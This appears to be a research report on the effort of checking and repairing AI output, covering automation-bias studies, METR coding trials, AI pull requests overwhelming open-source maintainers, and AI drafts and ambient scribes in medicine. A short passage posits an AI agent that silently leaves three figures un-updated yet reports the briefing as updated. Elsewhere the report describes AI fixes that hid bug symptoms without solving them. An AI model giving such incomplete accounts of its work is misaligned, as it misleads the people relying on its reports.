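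Workers who are bad at checking cause the employer larger losses. Checking is not worth any effort for them, so they either do the task by hand or delegate it unchecked. Delegating lowers the chance of success from 75 to 65 percent, and the worker loses 1.4 units as a result. Workers who need slightly less than 1.4 units of effort to do the task are therefore right, for themselves, to do it by hand, while those who need slightly more are right to delegate everything. The employer loses 2.6 units on each delegated task, and the effort saved is worth only about 0.4 units to the employer. Huang and colleagues also find that a more capable AI can make matters worse, because more weak checkers then choose to delegate.

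To show how real data could fit into their model, the researchers use records of a clinician who read 38 cases with and without AI. The clinician took 117 seconds per case with AI and 173 without, but matched the experts on every diagnosis in 39.5 percent of cases with AI and 44.7 percent without, a difference of two cases. The researchers present this as an illustration, not a test. Their model proves that people could stop checking without any bias, but it does not establish whether bias plays a role in practice.

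### Bias or a sensible saving of effort

Researchers disagree about whether over-trust is a fault in people's judgment or a reasonable way to save effort. The two accounts predict different behaviour, so the question is better tested by observing people than by asking them, since even Vasconcelos and colleagues think that much of the weighing of effort against benefit is subconscious. People who are saving effort sensibly should check more when checking gets easier, when mistakes have worse consequences for them and when errors become more common. They should also remain aware that an answer they have not checked might be wrong.

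The maze studies support the predictions about effort and cost, but the evidence on money is mixed. Beck and colleagues offered half of their participants a £0.75 bonus for finishing in the most accurate tenth, and it made no meaningful difference. This was a weak test, because the bonus was worth about 7 pence to the average participant and no bonus can help people catch errors they don't understand.

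People respond to how often an AI fails, but perhaps not enough. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people an AI tool attempting ten diagrams and failing at one, three or five of them. The participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each one it got right. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. If bids had fallen in proportion to the tool's success rate, the average after five failures would have been 15 cents. Participants may have had good reason to give some weight to their earlier experience of AI, and a bid measures willingness to use a tool, not to check it. Still, the emissions experiment also suggests that people are slow to update, because participants whose first three figures were all wrong were no better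 at catching later errors than those whose first three were all right.

Beliefs about AI in general had more influence. Nearly half of the participants in the emissions experiment had answered questions about their attitudes to AI a week earlier. Those who viewed AI more favourably missed more errors and were less accurate, although everyone checked the same ten tables. A person's opinion of AI doesn't show whether a particular figure matches a table, so this looks like bias, although the sceptics may have differed in other ways too.

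People often become more confident when they rely on AI, and this is the finding that is hardest to explain as saving effort. Someone who knowingly skips a check should be less sure of the answer, but in the film-question experiment by Marcoccia and colleagues, wrong AI advice made people much more confident. Skitka's students also followed wrong instructions with reliable gauges in front of them, although they were tracking a moving target at the same time, so even a glance at the gauges took attention away from that task.

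Overall, the evidence suggests that people do ration the effort they spend on checking, but often misjudge how likely an error is. Making a check easier will therefore not help someone who already feels sure the output is right.

### What workers say about it

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. They described 936 tasks and said they had thought critically in 59 percent of them, mostly by setting clear goals, refining their requests and checking the results.

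The more confident people were that the AI could do a task, the less likely they were to report thinking critically about it. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale roughly halved the odds. People who were more confident in their own ability to do the task, or to evaluate the AI's output, reported more critical thinking. General trust in AI made no difference among people who made similar task-by-task judgments.

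Respondents also explained in their own words what kept them from thinking critically. Most of their reasons match a term in the checking rule.

| Reason | Respondents who mentioned it | Term in the rule |
|---|---|---|
| They trusted or relied on the AI for the task | 83 | p seems low |
| They had trouble inspecting the output, for instance because they didn't know the subject | 58 | d is low, or c is high |
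| The task was trivial | 55 | L is small |
| They lacked time | 44 | c is too high |
| It wasn't part of their job | 11 | Someone else bears L |

A sales representative said that missing a daily quota could mean losing the job, which left little room to think about the AI's answers. Someone who wrote marketing campaigns with ChatGPT left the checking and rewriting to another part of the team. Neither choice is obviously irrational, though the second works only if the colleagues do check.

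The survey records what people remember and report, and it cannot show that confidence causes them to think less. It also doesn't measure whether their confidence was justified. Someone who has seen a model correct grammar hundreds of times without a mistake is right to stop checking its grammar, but would be recorded as a confident user who thinks less critically.

### Why checks get worse

The rule treats d as fixed, but it tends to fall when errors are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered images. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent of the images did. They gave up sooner when tools were rare. If something similar happens when people read AI drafts, a more accurate model makes checking less worthwhile both because there are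 fewer errors to find and because each one is easier to miss. But reading a draft differs from scanning an image, and a reader who knows the subject may notice a wrong figure without searching for it.

A run of good output also makes people check less. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people operate a simulated process-control system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults, and recorded how much of the available information they looked at before accepting a diagnosis. Participants generally looked at too little to verify the diagnosis. Those who had seen the aid fail during training checked more than those who had only seen it work, and those who later followed a wrong diagnosis tended to have checked the least. In the emissions experiment, three correct figures at the start had no such effect, but three may be too few to create a habit. Beck and colleagues acknowledge that their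 ten-item task may have been too short to show changes over time.

Text that is easy to read can seem more likely to be true. Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed people short factual statements in colours that stood out well or badly against the background, and people judged the easier-to-read statements true slightly more often. Language models produce fluent text whether or not it is accurate, so a reader who takes fluency as a sign of accuracy will underestimate the chance that the text is wrong.

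A finished appearance may work in the same way. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) analysed 9,830 conversations with Claude, about 12 percent of which produced a document, code or similar output. Users gave more direction at the start of these conversations and were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal than in other conversations. But they were 3.7 points less likely to check facts, 3.1 points less likely to question the model's reasoning and 5.2 points less likely to notice missing context. These differences are small, and Anthropic offers other explanations for them. Factual precision may matter less for some tasks, such as designing an app, and people may test code or show a draft to a colleague outside the conversation, which the analysis did not cover.

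Supervising AI is also tiring. *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,488 workers at large US companies by the consulting firm BCG. It uses "brain fry" to mean mental fatigue from excessive use or constant monitoring of AI tools. Of the AI users, 14 percent said they had experienced it, and those most at risk used several tools or oversaw several AI agents (Axios, *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds*, 2026). Workers whose use of AI required a lot of oversight reported 14 percent more mental effort, 12 percent more fatigue and 19 percent more information overload (Rogelberg, *‘AI brain fry’ is real*, 2026).

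*AI Brain Fry*, a newsletter article based on an interview with one of the researchers, reports that affected workers made 39 percent more major errors. Its author, a senior adviser to BCG, describes doing AI-assisted research one Friday and realising at about two in the afternoon that they were missing mistakes they would have noticed an hour earlier. The article also reports that brain fry was nearly twice as common in marketing as in sales. Bedard explains that quality is more subjective in marketing, so people find it harder to tell when a piece of work is done. That fits Feigh's point that verification has no natural stopping point.

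The survey does not establish that monitoring AI causes errors. Heavy workloads may lead people to use more AI tools, feel more tired and make more mistakes, and the survey relies on self-reports. If monitoring does tire people, though, each further check takes more effort and is less likely to find an error, so a reviewer late in the day has good reason to stop even though the output is no more reliable than before.

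### How the output itself makes checking harder

Checking is fastest when the reader knows where to look. A colleague who writes "I think it was about £4 million, but please confirm" tells the reader which figure to check. Most AI drafts have an even tone that doesn't show which claims are doubtful. If a briefing contains thirty claims and each takes a minute to check, checking them all takes half an hour. If the model reliably marked its six lowest-confidence claims, the reader might find most of the errors in six minutes. But the marks would have to be accurate, because a reader who checks only those six claims will miss any error in the other 24.

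Unnecessary length directly adds to the work of checking. A two-page answer to a simple question gives the reader more claims to verify and may bury the one that matters. Padding with correct but irrelevant statements also makes errors a smaller share of the text, and Wolfe and colleagues found that people miss the most errors when errors are rare. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers and colleagues, 2025) found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the answers were no more accurate.

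A model's report on its own work can cause a different problem if it leaves out what the model did not do. Suppose the assistant asks an AI agent to update twelve figures in a briefing from a new budget. The agent can't find three of them, leaves the old numbers in place and reports that it has updated the briefing. The assistant can't catch this by reading the report, because the report contains no wrong figures. To find the gap, the assistant has to go back to the original request and check all twelve figures against the budget, which is most of the work the agent was supposed to save. If the report had included a sentence naming the three missing figures, the assistant would have had to look up only those.

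## Checking and repairing AI-written code

Researchers have timed correction work more closely in software than in any other field. Software projects record each proposed change, the reviewers' comments on it and the decision to accept or reject it. Developers also do most of their work on a screen, which researchers can record.

### From a draft to a merged change

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a small programming task. A function that splits text into sentences had a bug that made it count each extra exclamation mark in "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!" as a separate sentence.

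Suppose a developer asks an AI tool to fix this. The developer reads the lines the tool changed and runs some tests. "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!" now comes back as one sentence, but "what??" still comes back as two. The developer traces the fault to a condition that covers only exclamation marks. They can edit the condition by hand, or describe the failure to the tool and let it try again. A second attempt is easy to request but may alter lines that were right the first time, so the developer has to read the changes and run the tests again.

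Once satisfied, the developer opens a pull request, which proposes the change to the project. A maintainer, who can accept changes, reads the code and looks at the results of the project's automated tests. The maintainer then merges the change or asks for corrections, in which case the developer repeats the same steps. Two people therefore check the same code, and the maintainer has to work out what the change is for and why it is written that way. If the developer skips their own check, the maintainer has to do all the checking.

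### Two trials of the time AI saves

In the first half of 2025, Becker, Rush and their colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates what AI systems can do, ran a randomized trial with 16 experienced developers of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. The developers listed 246 real tasks, which took two hours on average, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for each task. Most used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

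The developers took 19 percent longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. They had predicted that AI would cut the time by 24 percent, and after the trial they still believed that AI had cut it by 20 percent.

To find out where the time went, the researchers labelled screen recordings in steps of about ten seconds. In the 44 usable recordings of tasks where AI was allowed, developers spent about 9 percent of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and 4 percent waiting for it. They also spent time writing prompts. Compared with tasks where AI was not allowed, they were idle slightly more often and spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. They accepted less than 44 percent of what Cursor generated. All of them said they had to modify AI code, 75 percent said they read every line of it, and 56 percent said they often had to make major changes. One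 developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then threw all of the code away and wrote the solution by hand.

Checking and waiting do not fully explain the slowdown. A task that would take 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it. Based on how developers divided their time in the recordings, they spent 11 of those minutes reviewing and cleaning up output, 5 waiting, and the other 103 on everything else, including prompts. By these rough figures, they would have saved no time even if the output had arrived instantly and needed no checking or cleanup.

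Becker and colleagues think AI slowed the developers down partly because they knew their projects so well. The slowdown was greater on the kinds of task they had done before. The tools also had no access to unwritten knowledge, such as that a particular line had to stay because older data depended on it. AI could help a great deal with unfamiliar work. One developer, who was using Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when someone records a change) for the first time, thought the task would have taken three hours longer without AI. Some developers also found work with AI less tiring, which may be why 69 percent kept using Cursor after the trial.

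In February, METR (2026) reported on a second trial, which began in August 2025 with newer tools. It involved 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks in 143 projects.

| Group | Time with AI compared with no AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
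| Second trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both intervals from the second trial include zero, so neither group shows a reliable saving. METR still believes the true saving is larger, because the trial missed many of the people and tasks that AI helps most. More developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. Some developers left tasks unfinished when they were randomly assigned to do them without AI, and one completed none of those tasks.

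Other problems made the results harder to interpret. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people. Developers who used AI agents often worked on something else while an agent ran, and some found it hard to say how long each task had taken. Some also said that the quality of the finished work, or how many tests and how much documentation they wrote, depended on whether they had used AI.

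The argument for a larger saving is plausible, but it relies partly on how much time developers expected AI to save them, and developers in the first trial misjudged this even after finishing the work. Still, the developer who avoided the 20-hour tasks would have to be wrong by a factor of ten for AI to save no time on them. METR concludes that AI probably speeds developers up more than it did in early 2025, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase.

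### Passing the tests and being mergeable

The developers in both trials could correct the AI as they worked. METR's *Research Update*, published in August 2025, instead tested an agent that used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and worked alone on 18 tasks from two of the first trial's projects. The projects' developers had already solved these tasks and written tests for their solutions, which the agent did not see. The agent's code passed those tests 38 percent of the time.

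The researchers then read 15 of the agent's pull requests in full and judged that none was fit to merge as submitted. They recorded five kinds of defect.

| Defect | Failed the tests (11 pull requests) | Passed the tests (4 pull requests) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests for the new code | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
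| Formatting, style-check or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other quality problems, such as code that is hard to read or maintain | 64% | 50% |

Every pull request had at least three of these five defects, and three had all of them. The four that passed the tests were not clearly better in other respects, and one of them still did not do its main job properly.

The researchers estimated that a person would need an average of 42 minutes to make one of these pull requests mergeable. The average was 26 minutes for the four that had passed the tests, which implies about 48 minutes for the rest. The original developers had taken 1.3 hours (78 minutes) to do the tasks. Repair would therefore take a little over half as long as doing the work from scratch, or a third as long when the code had passed the tests.

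METR describes these estimates as very rough. The people who made them were not the projects' maintainers, and they could compare the agent's solution with the finished human one. A maintainer with a new pull request has no such solution and must first find out what is wrong, so the estimates probably leave out much of the work of checking. On the other hand, the estimates are for repairs made by a person. Telling the agent that it forgot the documentation might take much less time than writing it.

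METR published a larger comparison in March 2026, this time with real maintainers. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that takes 500 issues from open-source projects and scores an AI system's code by running tests. Four maintainers from three of those projects reviewed 296 pull requests written by five AI models, 265 of which had passed the tests. To see how consistent merge decisions are, they also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. They did not know which pull requests came from AI.

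The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of the human changes, even though all of them had been merged before. Whether a change is mergeable therefore depends partly on who reviews it. METR treated 68 percent as a full score, so a model with a 34 percent acceptance rate would score 50. Even with this adjustment, the models scored an average of 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than on the automated tests, and maintainers would have rejected about half of the pull requests that passed the tests.

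Some rejected changes did not solve the problem or broke other code, while others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Newer models did better. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality, though GPT-5's code quality was lower than that of Anthropic's models. Acceptance by maintainers also appeared to be rising about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than benchmark scores, but the difference was smaller and no longer statistically significant when METR counted only models that led the field when released.

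Each model had one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and tries again, so these figures do not show that the models were incapable of writing mergeable code. But the study was lenient in another respect, because the maintainers were told to ignore missing tests, the most common defect in the August review. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so the 24-point gap is weak evidence about the models that developers use now.

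In ordinary projects, agents can revise their work. Alam, Mondal and Roy (2026), in *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?*, examined 8,106 bug fixes that five coding agents had submitted on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. Projects had merged 65 percent of them and closed 26 percent without merging, and the rest were still open. The merge rate was 82 percent for OpenAI's Codex but only 42 percent for GitHub Copilot. These rates are much higher than zero out of 15. However, a merged fix may have gone through several rounds of correction first, and the merge rate does not measure how long those rounds took.

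### What newer models can do

AI systems have become much better at programming since these studies. In METR's November 2026 capability report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measured how long a task can be, in hours of skilled human work, for a model to have a 50% chance of completing it. This was about an hour in March 2025. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and they usually match or beat the skilled people who tried METR's coding and optimization tasks.

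The models are weaker where success depends on judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Code review also requires judgment, because tests can often show whether a change works, but not whether the project needs it or whether it will make later changes harder.

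Work inside companies may also differ from benchmark tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared benchmark-based estimates of the length of task that models complete 80 percent of the time with figures OpenAI and Google published on their own internal use. The benchmark-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Because the tasks compared are of very different kinds, the ratios do not measure how much correction AI code needs, but they suggest caution about assuming that a model with a 27-hour score can do 27 hours of ordinary work unsupervised.

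Developers are producing more code, however. The research group Epoch AI studied 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex and had three AI models estimate how long each merged pull request would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2025, contributors produced more than 24 hours' worth of work, by this measure, on 2 percent of their working days. A year later, they did so on 8 percent. Epoch AI treats these estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, because people without AI would have built less or built it differently. Anyone who reviews the output of one such day has to check code that would have taken an engineer an estimated 24 hours or more to write without AI.

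### Fewer faults per change, more changes to review

Better models reduce the time spent on each change, but the total also depends on the number of changes. With c, p and F again standing for checking time, the chance of an error and fixing time, reviewers who check all N changes and catch every error spend a total of

N × (c + p × F)

Suppose a maintainer receives ten AI-written changes a week. Each takes 20 minutes to check, and half contain an error that takes another 40 minutes to fix. The maintainer spends 200 minutes a week checking and 200 fixing, or 400 in total. If a better model reduces the share with errors to one in ten, the total falls to 240 minutes. But if contributors then send 20 changes a week, it rises to 480. Even if none of the 20 contained an error, checking them would still take 400 minutes.

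A maintainer of a small tool with a few users could reasonably stop checking AI-written code once errors became rare enough. But an error in a library that thousands of other programs use can cause serious harm, so checking can be worthwhile there even when errors are rare.

There is evidence that AI-written code is wrong less often than it used to be. Miguel de Icaza, who maintains SwiftTerm, a library for building terminal programs, estimates that about 80 percent of its pull requests involve AI. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (2026), he recalls that early AI fixes hid the symptoms of a bug without solving it, but says that over the past year they have gone from plainly wrong to roughly right. This can reduce a maintainer's work overall. Bug reports used to wait until de Icaza had a free evening to write a fix, but users can now send one close to what the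 project needs.

The number of pull requests has risen sharply in some projects. Andrew Lamb helps maintain Apache DataFusion, open-source software for querying data. Lamb (2026) reports in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* that the project had about 300 open pull requests in the summer and 500 by mid-October. The number of people submitting their first pull request each month more than tripled between June and October. One account opened 12 pull requests in less than three hours. On some days, automated tests waited more than seven hours to start because so many were queued.

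The code in many of these changes works but solves the wrong problem, or one that nobody has. A model that writes better code won't necessarily prevent this, because the contributor decides what to ask it for. Lamb notes that human contributors make the same mistakes. But a person who had to learn the project and write the change by hand could not make them 12 times in an afternoon, and their effort was evidence that they cared about the result.

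Maintainers can also waste time reviewing correct code that is redundant. Alam and colleagues examined 326 of the agents' fixes that projects had closed without merging. The most common reason, at 22 percent, was that another pull request had already solved the problem. Failed tests accounted for 18 percent and wrong or incomplete fixes for 15 percent.

It is harder to tell how many projects have this problem. In *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026) searched 10,000 popular software projects for pull requests that maintainers had labelled or retitled with "slop" (low-value AI-generated work) or similar terms, and found 1,786. There were at most a handful each month until the middle of 2025, but 342 in May 2026 and 335 in July. Only 76 projects had any, and two of them accounted for 42 percent. Projects rarely merged these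 pull requests and typically closed them within three days.

That count is probably far too low, since most maintainers who reject a bad pull request have no reason to call it "slop". DataFusion, for example, labels suspect contributors "Prolific Author", which the search would have missed. Some of the growth may also reflect wider use of the word. The flagged pull requests came from 1,074 accounts, most of which had opened only one, which does not suggest that a few spammers are responsible. Many people who each send a single careless change can overload a maintainer without any of them seeing the effect.

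### How maintainers limit the work

Projects have responded partly by restricting what outsiders can submit. *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* (Chiang, 2026) describes several new controls on GitHub. Since June 2026, maintainers have been able to cap how many pull requests an outside contributor can have open at once. They can also accept pull requests only from approved collaborators. A website that tracks AI policies at large or widely used projects listed 221 in November. Of these, 24 ban AI-generated contributions, and most of the others accept them on conditions, for example that the contributor discloses AI use or that a person reviews the work first.

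DataFusion now allows most contributors at most three open pull requests at a time, so they have to choose which matter most. It also declines work from unsupervised agents. It runs tests on contributors' own computing allowance, which cut the wait from hours to minutes. Even so, Lamb wrote in December that the number of open pull requests was still rising.

Automated checks can reduce the time people spend checking code. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, spend no time on a pull request until it has passed all 200 automated checks, and according to Chiang, pull requests have not been a problem for the project. Reports of security flaws were a problem because a person has to read each one to judge whether the flaw is real. Over 15 percent of the reports to curl's reward scheme used to describe real flaws, but from 2025 fewer than 5 percent did, so the maintainers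 had to read more than 20 reports on average to find one real flaw, up from at most seven. They closed the scheme in January 2026 to remove the incentive to invent flaws.

A maintainer can also make the contributor do more of the work. Lamb describes a change to DataFusion that began with more than 1,200 lines of code and tests. After several rounds of requests, the project merged a 191-line version that showed clearly what the change did. Each round took a reviewer's time, but anyone who has to understand the code later will have much less to read.

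This approach fails when the contributor passes the requests straight to a chatbot. Lamb (2026), in *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects*, complained in October of receiving what looked like unedited AI replies within minutes of commenting. A maintainer who wants to correct AI code by prompting can do it directly, and a contributor who only relays messages adds work. Lamb now plans to concentrate on reviewing changes from people who use the software.

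MacManus (2026) reports in *PRs NOT Welcome* that the Flue and tldraw projects refuse pull requests from outsiders and that their maintainers use their own agents. The maintainers of AI SDK, a toolkit from the software company Vercel, had a backlog of more than 1,000 reported issues and almost 800 pull requests in June, and they deployed agents to work through it. In such a system, agents typically sort the incoming reports, reproduce the bug, write a fix and review it before a person decides whether to merge it. That person also directs the agents, so they are less likely to produce a well-written fix for a problem that nobody has.

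If agents can review code reliably, they could reduce the maintainer's share of the work even as the number of changes grows. But the maintainer has to decide how far to trust one AI system's review of another's code. Lamb reports that maintainers increasingly seem to approve pull requests solely because a coding agent has approved them, and that the quality of the code suffers. Lamb therefore now rereads approved pull requests before the project merges them.

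## Editing AI drafts in medicine and translation

A doctor who receives a bad AI draft still has to answer the patient, and a translator still has to deliver the translation, whereas a software maintainer can close a bad pull request. Both professions now edit machine drafts every day, and researchers have measured how long the editing takes and what it changes.

### Replies to patients

Many American health systems let patients write to their doctors through a secure website, and answering these messages has become a large part of doctors' work. In 2023, UC San Diego Health became one of the first to use a language model to draft replies. Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, compared 52 physicians who volunteered to try the drafts with 70 who worked without them. A draft usually appeared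 within a minute of the patient's message, and the physician could start from it or from a blank reply.

Physicians with AI drafts spent 21.8 percent longer reading before they began a reply, presumably because they had a second text to read. Their writing time did not change significantly, and their replies were 17.9 percent longer. The delay was only a few seconds per message. In the group that got the drafts first, median reading time rose from 26 seconds to 31. But the researchers had planned the study around a goal of cutting time spent on messages by 20 percent.

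One patient in the study wrote about knee and elbow pain. The draft began with a friendly sentence about the knee, which had improved, and then suggested that the elbow might need an X-ray or physical therapy. The physician kept the friendly sentence but replaced the advice, explaining that without a recent injury an X-ray was unlikely to show much and that an examination should come first. The draft contained no factual errors, so the physician needed medical judgment to see what to change.

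Later studies found a similar tradeoff. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* describes a hospital outside the English-speaking world where clinicians started from the AI draft for 58 percent of messages. They wrote faster when they did, but they also spent longer reading, which cancelled out the time saved. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 health professionals in New York used 19.4 percent of the drafts. Their system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80 percent that nobody answered, so staff had extra text to review for messages that needed no reply. Even so, they dealt with messages 6.76 percent faster.

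*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) examines why AI drafts need so much editing by comparing them with replies that clinicians wrote to the same kinds of message. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36 percent of their replies, while three small models without special instructions did so in 2 percent of their drafts. The models gave a medical assessment in 89 percent of drafts and a treatment plan in 82 percent, compared with 34 and 19 percent for clinicians. A doctor who wants to ask a question before giving advice therefore has to delete the advice and write the question.

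The researchers estimate that the best models would save a clinician 25 to 26 percent of the editing, and that a reply written by another clinician would save 24 percent. Much of the editing therefore comes from differences between doctors, so a more capable model will not remove it unless it also learns how each doctor writes.

These estimates compare a draft with what a clinician wrote without seeing the draft. Clinicians who start from a draft seem to keep far more of it. When physicians at the hospital outside the English-speaking world kept more than a tenth of a draft, they kept about 86 percent of it. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the hospitals and models differed and doctors could discard drafts they disliked. But the gap is wide enough to suggest that drafts change what doctors tell patients.

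In a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, primary care doctors sent AI drafts containing errors that the researchers had planted. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), a physician reviewed 100 drafts from Stanford's system, with no planted errors, and found at least one error in 57 of them. Software had already flagged half of that sample as faulty, so the rate among all drafts is probably lower. Most of the errors concerned clinical reasoning, which a reader cannot check by looking for awkward sentences.

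### Notes drafted from a recorded visit

An ambient scribe is software that records a conversation between doctor and patient and drafts the note for the medical record. The doctor reads, edits and signs the draft. Other clinicians rely on the note for later treatment, insurers use it to decide what to pay, and a court may read it if something goes wrong.

In *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026), 30 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine explained what they look for when editing drafts. Some drafts had attributed a spouse's organ transplant to the patient. Another included a discussion of chemotherapy for a different patient, because a nurse had come into the room to ask about it. Drafts also turned a doctor's "possibly" into a firm diagnosis. Many edits didn't correct errors but shortened long passages, noted symptoms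 the patient had denied having, or supplied details insurers require.

The same research group classified 713 edits from 200 notes in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026). Of these edits, 40 percent involved tests, procedures and orders, 30 percent symptoms, 27 percent medication, 26 percent diagnoses and only 7 percent style. These are not error rates, because deleting a true but irrelevant symptom counts as an edit to symptoms. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) found that clinicians mainly cut and reorganised the AI drafts.

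In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) asked physicians at UC Davis to assess AI-drafted notes on their own patients for errors, usually within hours of the visit. The physicians rated the harm each error could do if nobody corrected it, from 0 to 5.

| Type of error | Share of 356 drafts | Share with an error rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
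| Left out something the physician would have included | 18.0% | 2.0% |
| Invented something nobody had discussed | 11.5% | 2.5% |
| Included or misattributed something from the conversation by mistake | 9.3% | 1.4% |
| Biased language or selection | 1.1% | 0.6% |

About two thirds of the drafts had no problems, and 5.3 percent had an error that could cause serious harm, such as a wrong dose or an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain. At that rate, a doctor who used the scribe for 20 visits a day would have to catch about one such error a day. The pilot ran in summer 2024, and newer scribes may do better.

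But the error rate depends heavily on what counts as an error. *One note in three* (2026) audited 565 notes from three commercial scribes, using AI models to flag possible errors and other AI models to try to refute them. In 31.3 percent of the notes, at least one error survived this process, close to the share that the UC Davis physicians found. The agreement may be a coincidence, because in a sample of the notes, the share with an error ranged from 28 to 97 percent depending on the standard the auditors applied. In some notes on telephone consultations, the scribes recorded what the patient said as findings from a physical examination, which is impossible by phone.

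It is less clear how many of these errors survive the doctor's review. At UC Davis, physicians changed a median of 9 percent of the words and signed 14.9 percent of the notes without changing anything. They may still have checked those notes, since most drafts had no errors. But individual physicians changed between 1.9 and 69.3 percent of the words on average, a range that is hard to explain by differences in draft quality alone. *For the record*, a review of dictation and scribe software, cites evidence from speech-recognition notes that human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6 percent to 7.8 percent. The paper adds that omissions may be especially hard to notice. A doctor can see a wrong dose on the page, but has to remember discussing a scan to notice that the note leaves it out. Omissions were also the most common error at UC Davis.

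### Time saved and burnout

Randomized trials suggest that AI scribes save doctors a modest amount of time, even after editing. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac and colleagues (2025) assigned 238 physicians to use one of two scribes or work as usual for two months. Time spent on notes fell by 9.5 percent with Nabla, compared with the control group, but did not change significantly with Microsoft's DAX Copilot. Physicians used the scribes in only about three visits out of ten. If all of Nabla's saving came from those visits, it would be roughly a third of their usual documentation time. Burnout and workload scores improved with both products, but physicians reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally".

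In *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, Afshar and Baumann (2026) gave 66 practitioners at UW Health in Wisconsin access to an AI scribe at randomly assigned times. A summary by Rethinking Clinical Trials, *Grand Rounds January 30, 2026* (2026), reports 20 percent less burnout, 21 fewer minutes a day on notes and 30 fewer minutes of work outside working hours. The last figure is unreliable because the way the researchers processed the usage data created some extreme values. When they excluded these, the saving outside working hours fell to about 11 minutes and was no longer statistically significant, while the saving on notes stayed at about 20 minutes.

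Larger but less rigorous studies give similar figures. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* describes a study by Rotenstein and colleagues that followed 8,581 clinicians at five academic centres and linked scribes to 16 fewer minutes of documentation per eight scheduled hours. Usage logs at a single medical group showed that frequent users saved 13.6 minutes a day, while most users believed they were saving hours each week (*Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*). The daily saving adds up to a little over an hour in a five-day week, so the two figures are closer than they look. However, the meta-analysis *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* rates the evidence for time savings as low in certainty, with a range that includes no saving.

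Burnout often improves more than one would expect from the time saved. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* followed 263 clinicians in six health systems and found that, among those in outpatient clinics, the share with burnout fell from 51.9 to 38.8 percent after 30 days with a scribe. That study had no control group, and the study of a single medical group found no significant change in burnout. The randomized trials are stronger evidence, but participants knew whether they had a scribe and reported their own burnout, so enthusiasm for the tool may account for some of the improvement. Rebecca Mishuris, a senior author of the five-centre study, says in Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in EHR Documentation Time* that the time saved is unlikely to explain all of the change in burnout. Clinicians interviewed after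 the Wisconsin trial described less stress and more attention to the patient, so listening without typing may be a relief even if the note takes nearly as long to finish.

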